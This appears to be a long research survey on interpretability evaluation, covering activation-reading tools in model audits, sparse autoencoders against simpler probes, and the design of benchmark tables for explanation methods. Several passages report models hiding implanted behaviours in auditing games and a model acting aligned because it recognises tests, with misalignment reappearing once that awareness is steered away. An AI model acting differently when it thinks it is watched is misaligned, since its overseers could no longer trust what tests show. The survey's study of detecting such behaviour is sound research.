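The tools' output did affect the agents' answers. With the NLA, Opus 4.8 predicted more often that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on edits that made no difference and fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

In one of the gains, a user asked for a small model to run a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which cannot generate text. The proposed edit added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The NLA's descriptions did not mention the difference between models that can generate text and those that can't, so the agent correctly lowered its estimate of how likely the edit was to help.

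In another case, the NLA misled the agent. Gemma had to look up a channel on Twitch, a video streaming site, but the user had not named one. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA's text described examples of famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, the agent had leaned towards the right answer.

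The descriptions usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A language model checked the NLA output for 479 edits that changed the behaviour and found an explicit statement of the causal link in only three cases (0.6%). Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the edits that changed the behaviour and 30% of those that did not. But the agent could get most of the same information from the conversation, and adding the hints to its prediction improved the score by only 0.001.

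Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why similar tools succeed in auditing games. Implanting a behaviour tends to leave something out of place in the activations. If a model is hiding the word "moon", for instance, an oracle may find the idea of the moon in an unrelated conversation, and an auditor only has to notice that it doesn't belong. In the randomNum case, however, the ideas of a maximum and a minimum were what one would expect to find. The auditor needed to know that these names had caused the mistake, and the tools rarely supply that kind of information.

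The explanation fits both sets of results, but the study did not test it directly. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, in which case a tool would have to trace the calculation through the network's weights. Or the information may be there, but current tools may fail to extract it.

The paper acknowledges several limits. The agents could read activations but not steer the model by changing them, because that would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. Some results may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so nobody knows how high a perfect tool would score. The study also kept only behaviours with a clear cause that an edit to the prompt could reveal. Anyone with access to the model could test such a cause directly, without the tool.

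Activation tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, such as finding out whether a model behaved well because it internally classified the situation as a likely test. The tools' failure on easier questions suggests they may also fail in these cases, but doesn't prove that they will.

### A global question and a local one

Activation tools sometimes helped in AuditBench, where the task is global (finding a model's hidden pattern of behaviour), but not in CHIVE, where it is local (explaining what caused a particular response). AuditBench also uses implanted behaviours, while CHIVE uses natural ones. The AuditBench agent can question the model but has to think of the hypothesis itself, whereas the CHIVE agent is given a hypothesis and cannot question the model. Any of these differences could explain the results, so the comparison does not show that activation tools are better suited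 to global questions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites the CHIVE results as showing that such tools bring agents no clear gains. This claim is too broad, because the tools helped on some AuditBench models and the NLA succeeded in Marks and colleagues' game.

Some researchers see NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses, a use that CHIVE does not test. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's text suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

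Karvonen and colleagues checked whether an auditor would have needed the NLA for this. They gave two older Claude models a description of the behaviour, without any activations, and asked for five possible causes. The faulty training data was among the first three suggestions in all ten attempts by Opus 4.1 and in six of ten by Opus 4.5. In the three other published cases they examined, the cause found with the NLA was among the first three suggestions at least eight times in ten. An NLA might still save time by narrowing several suggestions to one, but neither study measured that.

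## Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that gave auditing agents mixed help. Researchers have also used them to classify text, steer a model's output and look for unexpected patterns in data. In each case, researchers have compared them with a simpler method, so we can see how they perform against alternatives across several tasks.

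### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. If only a few concepts are present at a time, we should be able to identify them from the activation.

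Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the calculation in two steps:

z = f(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The encoder compares x with every feature, and f sets the weak matches to zero, leaving a sparse code z in which nearly every entry is 0. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its entry in z and adds the results to give the reconstruction, x̂. Training adjusts the W and b terms. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, x has 2,304 numbers. The sparse autoencoders that Korznikov and colleagues trained on it have 73,728 features, and about 160 are active at once in their main comparison.

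Suppose the activation is (3.4, 3.7), there are four features, and both b terms are zero. The match with feature C is 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 3.7 = 5. The encoder keeps any match above 4.

| Feature | Direction | Match | Entry in the sparse code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3.4 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1) | 3.7 | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.8) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| D | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.5 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This misses the activation by (0.4, −0.3), a squared error of 0.25.

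In a common version, training minimises a loss equal to the squared error plus a penalty λ for each active feature. If λ is 1, using C alone gives a loss of 1.25, while using A and B reproduces the activation exactly but gives a loss of 2, so training favours C. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.35 and 0.2, so it favours A and B. The loss depends only on accuracy and sparsity, not on which concepts the language model uses.

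After training, another language model usually labels each feature by reading texts that activate it. A user can also increase a feature's value. For example, raising C from 5 to 8 adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation, which becomes (5.2, 6.1). If C represents baseball, the original model should write more about baseball.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had hoped sparse autoencoders would make any activation readable, which would have made many other tasks easier. The team also predicted that classifiers built on a few features would work better on unfamiliar data.

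### Classification

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested classification on 113 yes-or-no datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as one for predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. The main baseline was a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. For the sparse autoencoder version, they trained a similar classifier on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

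One experiment tested what a practitioner would gain from having a sparse autoencoder as well as simpler methods. For each dataset, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data, once with the sparse autoencoder among the candidates and once without it. With plenty of training data, this procedure chose the sparse autoencoder for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score was slightly lower than when it was excluded.

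The sparse autoencoder brought no average improvement when examples were scarce, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong, even though ready-made concepts should help most when the training data is poor. Ordinary probes generally did better on eight datasets where the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99 where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase.

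An earlier study had found a small advantage for sparse autoencoders, and Kantamneni and colleagues looked for the reason. Their own probes read only the activation at the last token. The earlier study took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Copying this made the sparse autoencoder look much better, until they also let the rival read the whole text:

| Sparse autoencoder reads | Rival probe reads | Sparse autoencoder wins |
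|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% of datasets |
| Whole text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, whichever does better | Either, whichever does better | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage therefore came from giving one method more input than the other. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, an October survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) use this result to interpret a disagreement in the literature. Gallifant and colleagues had reported results in favor of sparse autoencoders, but had compared them with methods that used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that this weaker comparison may not explain the whole disagreement, since the studies also differed in their data and how they selected features.

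### Steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, asked two Gemma models to follow ordinary instructions while working in a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The simplest rival was a prompt telling the model to include the concept. A language model judged each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

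score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any mark makes the overall score zero. A method therefore gets no credit for inserting the concept if doing so makes the sentence unreadable.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect whether a text contains the concept:

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (guessing gives 0.5) |
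|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | – |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | – | 0.914 |

The sparse autoencoder scored poorly at detection largely because the automatic labels often pointed to an unsuitable feature. Using labelled examples to choose the feature raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but this did not improve steering, and counting words detected about as well. Detection scores are a poor predictor of steering performance, since the probe was nearly the best detector but steered worse than the sparse autoencoder.

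Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar gap on another benchmark, which tests control over the language a model writes in. Steering directly with average activations scored 84.5, and a version using sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods acted on different layers, partly because sparse autoencoders were available only for some layers, so the features may not account for the whole gap.

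Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated sparse autoencoders. They replaced the automatic labels with tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Sparse autoencoders then came close to AxBench's fine-tuning score but still did worse than prompting.

However, they kept only the roughly 50 features on each site that best matched a tag, while AxBench sampled its concepts from the full list of automatic labels. Their result shows that some features steer well, but not that a user with a particular concept in mind will find such a feature.

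Jørgensen and Hansen also suggest that comparing steering with prompting is unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions. The unfairness doesn't matter much to someone who only wants text about baseball and can write a prompt. Jørgensen and Hansen accept that steering is less useful in a product, because it damages the model somewhat. They see more value in using it for research, where successful steering helps confirm a feature's label.

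### Finding unknown patterns in data

Kantamneni and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for faults in datasets. One dataset, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. They found a feature that seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it disagreed with the label were in fact ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. Some of those disagreements may be the models' own mistakes, since native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with only 13% of the labels.

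An ordinary probe also picked out mislabelled sentences. But the single feature was considerably more accurate than the probe on the sentences whose labels the language models rejected, perhaps because a probe trained on faulty labels learns some of the errors. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have been less accurate than the probe on the correctly labelled ones.

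In another dataset, the task is to classify texts as written by a person or by ChatGPT. One feature scored 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about AI writing. They then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

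In both cases, the probe could have revealed the fault. But the researchers first noticed each fault through a feature and tried the probe afterwards, when they knew what to look for, so the comparison doesn't show that someone with only a probe would have found either one. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that a probe gives a single direction for the whole task, while a sparse autoencoder splits the task into many features that a researcher can examine separately.

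However, the labels on those features can be misleading. One feature identified Italian places almost perfectly, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether common benchmarks can distinguish a properly trained sparse autoencoder from one with random parts. They made three restricted versions. The first kept its random feature directions fixed during training, the second kept its random encoder fixed, and the third let each feature direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point.

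They then ran three kinds of test:

- Interpretability: one language model describes a feature, and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it.
- Probing: a classifier has to recognise a concept from a single feature.
- Causal editing: the researchers change features to alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as which language people speak there.

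The best handicapped autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. The corresponding scores were 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing test, so an autoencoder with random directions achieved 0.19 of the 0.22 points that the fully trained one gained over guessing.

Those figures take the best of the three handicapped versions on each test, and no single version did best on all of them:

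| Version | Reconstruction | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline figures also understate how often training helped. Across two language models, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

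Random directions can do well at probing because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. The good editing score has a different explanation, because it came from the version whose directions could move. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that at least one starting direction is that close to a given concept.

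This limit rules out an exact match with a concept's direction but leaves plenty of room for learning. With 2,304 dimensions, a concept's direction c is almost perpendicular to a random start r, so the direction 0.8r + 0.6c stays within the limit and has a similarity of 0.6 with the concept. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which lowers the possible similarity to about 0.3, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The score was 0.55 when the directions could not move at all.

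So a high score on these tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses. The features of a fully trained autoencoder may still be meaningful, and Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Four designs of sparse autoencoder each accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the common features and missed the rare ones.

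### Are the benchmarks reliable?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin scored the same autoencoder repeatedly, followed others through training, and compared scores with the ground truth on artificial data.

Two of the tests failed badly. Targeted Probe Perturbation switches off the features tied to one concept and checks whether recognition of other concepts survives. Spurious Correlation Removal tests whether an accidental association, such as one between profession and gender, can be removed from a classifier. Scores on both could fall as training continued. On the artificial data, a perfect autoencoder scored lower on Spurious Correlation Removal than 11 of 35 ordinary ones. At its standard setting, Targeted Probe Perturbation scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely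 the features matched the true ones. Chanin advises researchers to stop using both tests.

The remaining tests were better but often too noisy for the comparisons researchers make. Chanin trained four similar designs three times each, and only seven of 34 metrics reliably distinguished them. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, which is weak evidence of whether the features are real.

The most reliable test was a form of probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. With one feature, a difference of 0.004 between two single scores on this test is enough to distinguish it from noise. An older version with five datasets requires a difference of 0.035. Korznikov and colleagues used the older version, so in a single comparison, noise could produce or hide a gap about the size of the 0.03 they found between random and trained directions. They averaged over three training runs,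 which reduces this problem.

The noise may therefore have hidden part of the benefit of training, but it does not explain why ordinary probes beat sparse autoencoders, because that comparison used the larger collection of datasets.

### Simple methods first, or open-ended discovery?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team decided in 2025 to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The team later explained that it had spent much of 2024 improving reconstruction and sparsity without learning what the method was good for, and had learned far more from trying it on tasks. The team's prediction that the method would help with unfamiliar data was mostly false, and the method also did poorly at removing knowledge from models. The team thought sparse autoencoders had some benefits, but too few to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

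The team now recommends judging interpretability research by proxy tasks. A proxy task has a measurable result, and success at it should be evidence of progress towards a larger goal that researchers cannot yet test directly. The team's examples include predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour, which is close to what the CHIVE test measures. The team also recommends trying prompting, probing, simple steering and reading the model's written reasoning first, and developing more complicated methods only if those fail.

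In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that catches a model only when it writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a proxy task and still miss every subtler lie. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges this and advises researchers to keep checking whether a task still tracks the larger goal.

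Supporters of sparse autoencoders raise a different objection, that a task with a known answer doesn't test what the method does best. Researchers need a concept and examples of it before they can train a probe. A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of candidate concepts without labeled examples, and researchers can reuse them for many questions. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who cite a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues on this point, recommend a well-tuned probe for a known target but see a stronger case for sparse autoencoders in exploration.

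Google DeepMind's team largely agrees. It credits sparse autoencoders with revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead. When researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for it instead of using sparse autoencoders.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much discovery is worth, which is hard to measure. A list of successful discoveries leaves out the time researchers spent on features that led nowhere and what they might have found by other means. Auditing games allow a comparison between methods, and in them sparse autoencoders helped on some models but generally helped less than tools that generate varied prompts. Researchers could run a similar test on data by planting several unusual patterns in a text dataset and giving investigators equal time to find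 them. Some investigators would use a sparse autoencoder's features, and others would use a language model that reads samples of the text.

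## How should a benchmark table be laid out, and why are its entries hard to compare?

Anyone choosing an explanation method has to piece together results from studies with different tasks, users and measures. A benchmark table could put those results side by side, as Doshi-Velez and Kim intended with their matrix. But readers can compare two entries only if the table shows how researchers obtained each one.

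### A proposed layout

Each row would be a task, written as a question with a right answer. "Debugging" might become "Does this model's training data contain false ages?" The row would also give the scope of the question, the type of user and the time limit. Each column would be a method and its display, such as "SHAP, as a chart of many cases", because people may do better with one display than another.

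Each cell would give the baseline, the uplift with its interval, the number of users and the level of evaluation. For example, the entry for LIME on the furniture question would be "baseline 48.6%; uplift +20.8 points (7.2 to 34.4); 20 users per group; human-grounded".

Five tasks from earlier sections illustrate this layout. The first table gives the details that apply to a whole row, with the amount of work as a stand-in for the time limit.

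| Row | Question | Scope | Users | Work | Baseline | Level of evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Would a longer item cost more? | Local | Crowd workers, 20 per group | 15 questions, after practice | 48.6% | Human-grounded |
| B | Does this system have a missing-value bug? | Global | Crowd workers, 20 per group | 15 questions, after practice | 40.7% | Human-grounded |
| C | Which answers about this income model and its data are right? | Global | 119 machine learning practitioners in five groups | 5 questions | 59.2% | Application-grounded, simplified task |
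| D | Does this circuit board have a defect? | Local | 48 factory workers in two groups | 200 images | 88.6% | Application-grounded |
| E | What hidden behaviour does this model have? | Global | An AI agent, 896 runs per tool | 25,000 tokens | 35.5% | AI user |

The second table gives the uplift in percentage points. An empty cell means the study did not test that method in that form, and an asterisk marks an entry that isn't comparable with those in other rows.

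| Row | LIME, scores for one case | SHAP, scores for one case | LIME, chart | SHAP, chart | Heat map | Honesty steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20.8 ± 13.6 | −7.2 ± 8.3 | | | | |
| B | | | +7.3 ± 7.5 | +26.7 ± 12.6 | | |
| C | | | | −16.8* | | |
| D | | | | | +7.7* | |
| E | | | | | | −13.2* |

Twenty-three of the 30 cells are empty. The three marked entries also lack intervals, which the table would need before anyone relied on those entries.

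Each asterisk is there for a different reason. In row C, people without a tool had to write code or read documentation, so the baseline involved much more work than the charts did. Row D uses balanced accuracy rather than the plain percentage of correct answers. In row E, the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses is right.

The SHAP chart column shows why these marks matter. Its entries are +26.7 for novices and −16.8 for experts, but only the novices had practised with feedback and knew that they were looking for a bug, and the charts may also have differed. The entries therefore don't establish that SHAP helps novices and harms experts.

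The user in row E is an AI agent, so the row doesn't fit any of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels, which evaluate explanations with either people or a formula. The table needs a separate label for AI agents because they now do some auditing themselves.

### How few studies could fill it

In the most recent count of tests with people, Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of 617 papers from 2023 and 2024, or about 68 studies. Of all the papers, 77% proposed a new method. If each of the 68 studies had measured uplift for a different cell, they would fill about a ninth of a 600-cell table.

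The count is approximate because the answers of the language model that classified the papers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25. The count also excludes human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for phrases such as "user evaluation". Only 253 papers contained such a phrase, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested explanations with people.

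That figure is probably too low, since a paper can report a user study without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine out of ten such studies, the true share would be only 7%.

Many of the 128 studies would not provide a usable entry. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several had only two or three experts. Many had participants judge whether the output was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was clearly faulty, and neither judgment measures uplift.

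### What a full table would cost

Suppose the table has ten tasks, ten methods and three types of user (lay people, machine learning practitioners and domain experts), and that each method comes in a local and a global version. That makes 10 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 600 cells. Some would be impossible to fill, since a natural-language autoencoder cannot explain a model that has no activations, but 600 is a reasonable starting point.

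The number of people in each group depends on the size of the effect that researchers want to detect:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the standardised mean difference. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which means that an explanation with no effect would produce a significant result one time in 20. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, which means that a real effect of size d would produce a significant result four times in five. The top of the fraction comes to about 15.7, so:

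- for d = 0.5, n = 15.7 / 0.25, or about 63 people per group
- for d = 0.09, n = 15.7 / 0.0081, or about 1,940 people per group.

The second value of d is the average uplift from explanations in Haag's pooled studies. Detecting an effect about a fifth as large takes about 31 times as many people, because the formula divides by d squared.

With two groups for every cell, filling the whole table would take 75,600 people to detect the larger effect and about 2.3 million to detect the smaller one. A third of them would have to be domain experts, which means 25,200 experts for the larger effect. By comparison, the radiology experiment with heat maps had 113 and the brain scan study had 35.

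By the same formula, a study with 20 people per group, as in rows A and B, has 80% power only for effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger. A non-significant result from a study that small is therefore very weak evidence that a method doesn't help.

Researchers could cut the cost in several ways:

| Plan | Cells tested | People needed for d = 0.5 | People needed for d = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
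| A separate baseline group for every cell | 600 | 75,600 | 2,325,600 |
| One baseline group per task and user type | 600 | 39,690 | 1,220,940 |
| Shared baselines, half of the cells | 300 | 20,790 | 639,540 |
| Shared baselines, after a screening stage that keeps a quarter of the cells | 150 | 11,340 | 348,840 |

Sharing baselines cuts the number of groups needed by almost half. The people who do a task without an explanation can serve as the comparison for all 20 versions of the methods, so the table needs 30 baseline groups instead of 600. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses this design on a small scale. Of its 100 participants, 20 solved puzzles with only the AI's prediction. Three other groups of 20 each saw the prediction plus either a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities for each answer, and a fifth group had no AI.

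However, an unusually weak baseline group makes every method on that task look good. Larger baseline groups reduce both this risk and the total number of participants needed. For d = 0.5, a baseline group of 172 with explanation groups of 39 would be as precise as using groups of 63 throughout, and would lower the total from 39,690 participants to 28,560.

A fractional design tests only some of the cells, chosen so that every method and every task appears equally often, and predicts the rest. The factorisation formula from earlier can make these predictions if there is enough data. For ten methods and ten tasks, with one type of user and one scope, a formula with one hidden factor has 36 independent numbers to estimate. Testing 50 of the 100 cells would leave 14 results for checking the fit. Two hidden factors would require estimating 51 numbers, too many for 50 results.

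Staged screening starts with cheap tests and uses human participants only for the most promising methods. Simulated users could do the first stage, as they did for the furniture and bug tasks. The screen could drop a good method, as the deletion test would have done with the heat maps for wolves and huskies. Researchers should also send a few randomly chosen rejected methods to the human stage to check how often the screen is wrong.

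*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests another kind of first stage, in which people do the task without explanations. Their mistakes show what information they lack, and researchers can then choose explanations that supply it. This could take little extra work, since the table needs those baseline groups anyway.

Even the smallest plan here may include too few people. If no explanation had any effect, 600 tests at the 5% level would still produce about 30 significant results by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would almost triple the number of people needed. Confirming a reversal also takes more people than confirming an uplift, because it involves two methods and two tasks. Detecting a change of 0.5 standard deviations in the gap between the methods would take about 126 people in each of four groups.

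### Different units and baselines

Studies of the same kind of task often measure different things. The measures in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) include whether users expected a system to make their diagnoses more accurate, how accurate those diagnoses were before and after AI support, and whether groups differed in their agreement. Users' expectations about accuracy cannot be converted into measured accuracy.

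The standardised mean difference puts different scales in common units, but the result also depends on the length of the test. Suppose everyone has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and an explanation adds 5 points. With 20 questions, people's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the standardised difference is 0.49. With five questions, the standard deviation is about 20 points and the difference is 0.24. The explanation is equally helpful in both cases. (Real people also differ in ability, which would make the gap between the two figures smaller.)

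Reporting the uplift in its original units, along with the standard deviation and the number of questions, would solve this problem. The baseline also has to be the same across a row, and if a task supplies a prediction, it has to be the prediction-only baseline. Otherwise a result like the neurosurgeons' would look much better than it was.

Even with the same baseline, two small uplifts can have different causes. *Explanations are a Means to an End* re-analysed experiments in which people used an AI to detect deceptive texts or judge a text's sentiment. All three explanations in the deception task reliably improved decisions. In the sentiment task, explanations helped little because they contained little relevant information that people did not already have. The same methods might still help with a harder task, so this table entry should not count as a general failure of the methods.

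### Methods, displays and settings

A study that compares two explanation methods often also compares their visual designs. This is why the explanations in Stefanowski's survey about animal pictures had to be redrawn in one style.

Presentation format can affect a ranking, as in this invented example. Suppose people are right 70% of the time with method A as a chart and 76% with it as text, while the figures for method B are 68% and 74%. Method A is 2 points better in either format, but a study that compared A's chart with B's text would put B ahead by 4 points. Testing both methods in both formats would reveal the effect of format, but would require two more groups.

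Differences in a method's settings also make entries hard to compare. In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) found that SHAP's explanations of a text classifier changed noticeably with the background data, the examples SHAP uses for comparison. A column labelled "SHAP" could therefore combine results from quite different explanations. The techniques people use also vary widely. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who reported using 16 different feature attribution techniques.

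*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard card for every new metric. The card records what the metric is supposed to measure, its assumptions, the evidence for it, and how a method could get a high score without being better. The worked example, a card for the deletion test, lists unnatural-looking pictures as one way this can happen.

Gipiškis and Kurasova designed the card for metrics, but a similar one could accompany each cell of a task table. It would list the display, software settings, practice questions and instructions. In the furniture study, the wording of the instructions alone misled many people.

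### Explanations that disagree

Two methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they had met this problem in their daily work. In 86% of responses to an online study, practitioners either resolved the disagreement with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

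Users may care less about this than developers do. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses and showed them alerts that a patient was about to deteriorate. Each alert came with the three main factors according to each of two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the second method's factors matched it.

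The clinicians were not very concerned as long as the alert was accurate, because they would examine the patient whatever reason it gave. However, every alert in the study was correct, and a clinician on a ward doesn't know in advance whether an alert is correct. Rahman and colleagues also recorded opinions rather than decisions, so the study can't show whether one of the methods would have led to better care.

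A benchmark table can hide real differences between methods when the methods often give the same explanation. Suppose two methods agree in 80% of cases, and in the other 20% people score 10 points higher with one than with the other. The average difference is then only 2 points, which most studies would miss. Researchers can include more cases where the methods disagree and report those results separately. They should also report how often such cases occur in normal use, so that readers don't mistake the 10-point difference for the average benefit.

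### Learning from one condition to the next

Having each person work both with and without an explanation greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If people's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, detecting an effect of 0.09 takes about 970 people, compared with about 3,880 split between two groups.

People improve with practice, so the apparent uplift from an explanation depends on whether they work with or without it first. Suppose an explanation adds 3 points and practice adds 4. If everyone works without the explanation first, the apparent uplift is 7 points. If half the people start with the explanation instead, their apparent uplift is 3 − 4 = −1, and the average of 7 and −1 is the correct 3 points.

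Balancing the order in this way works only if both halves learn equally. People who see the explanation first may remember something from it after it is removed, such as which feature the model relies on. If that adds 2 points to their later score without the explanation, their apparent uplift falls to −3 and the overall average to 2. The design therefore underestimates uplift most for the explanations that teach people the most.

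Using a separate group for each condition avoids this problem. Using only each person's first condition does too, but gives up the saving. The explanations always came second in the melanoma study, so a table should note that its result may include a practice effect.

### Missing cells and changing conditions

Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the tasks for testing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists this among the main problems in evaluating methods that study a model's internal workings. Papers often report selected examples or tasks where the method performs well, and may leave out failures.

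Suppose a method's true uplifts on ten tasks are 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0, −2, −4 and −6 points, which average 3. If its developers publish only the four best, the table shows an average of 9. The factorisation formula would then use those four results to predict the other six cells, and its predictions would probably be far too high.

It would help if someone other than the developers chose the tasks, or if researchers registered the cells they planned to test before seeing results. The table could then distinguish cells that nobody has tested from cells where a planned study produced no published result.

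A large table may also go out of date before it is complete. A team that filled ten cells a month would need five years to fill 600. In that time, developers would replace the models. If an explanation mainly makes people trust a model more, its uplift changes when a more accurate model is used. Stefanowski adds that explanations can go out of date even if nobody replaces the model, because the data it receives may change.

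Users also change with experience. The clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study expected to rely on explanations less once they had used a system for a while and seen that it was accurate. An uplift measured in a user's first hour with a tool may therefore not last a year.

Every entry should give its date and the version of the model. Researchers could also repeat the studies behind a few entries each year, using the original model and materials. If those results stayed the same while results with new models changed, the difference would probably be due to the models. If the repeated results changed too, the users had probably changed.

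### Existing tables and benchmark suites

Several published suites already compare many methods at once. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, tested six feature attribution methods on eight datasets and published leaderboards. The entries are metric scores, and no users took part. These are some of the results for a simple model that predicts income:

| Method | Share of top features that match a reference explanation | Change in prediction when important features change |
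|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.999 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.924 | 0.126 |
| SHAP | 0.363 | 0.062 |
| Random scores | 0.188 | 0.043 |

Higher is better in both columns. For this kind of model, gradients are proportional to the model's coefficients, so the nearly perfect score in the first row suggests that the reference explanation is the coefficients. SHAP scores badly because it measures something else. That difference would matter for the furniture question, which depends on slopes, but not necessarily for other tasks. In the missing-value task, which also used income data, crowd workers did 19.4 points better with SHAP than with LIME. Someone who relied on these two metrics would have chosen the wrong method for that task, although the models and displays were different.

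The rankings in OpenXAI also depend on which property a metric measures. Agarwal and colleagues measured stability as how much an explanation changed after small changes to the input. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, a method called Integrated Gradients averaged about 2, while LIME, SHAP and random scores fell between about 10 and 15. LIME ranks near the top for faithfulness but is close to random for stability. A single overall score would hide this difference, and an average over tasks would hide the reversal between LIME and SHAP. A leaderboard should keep the columns separate and let users decide which ones matter for their task.

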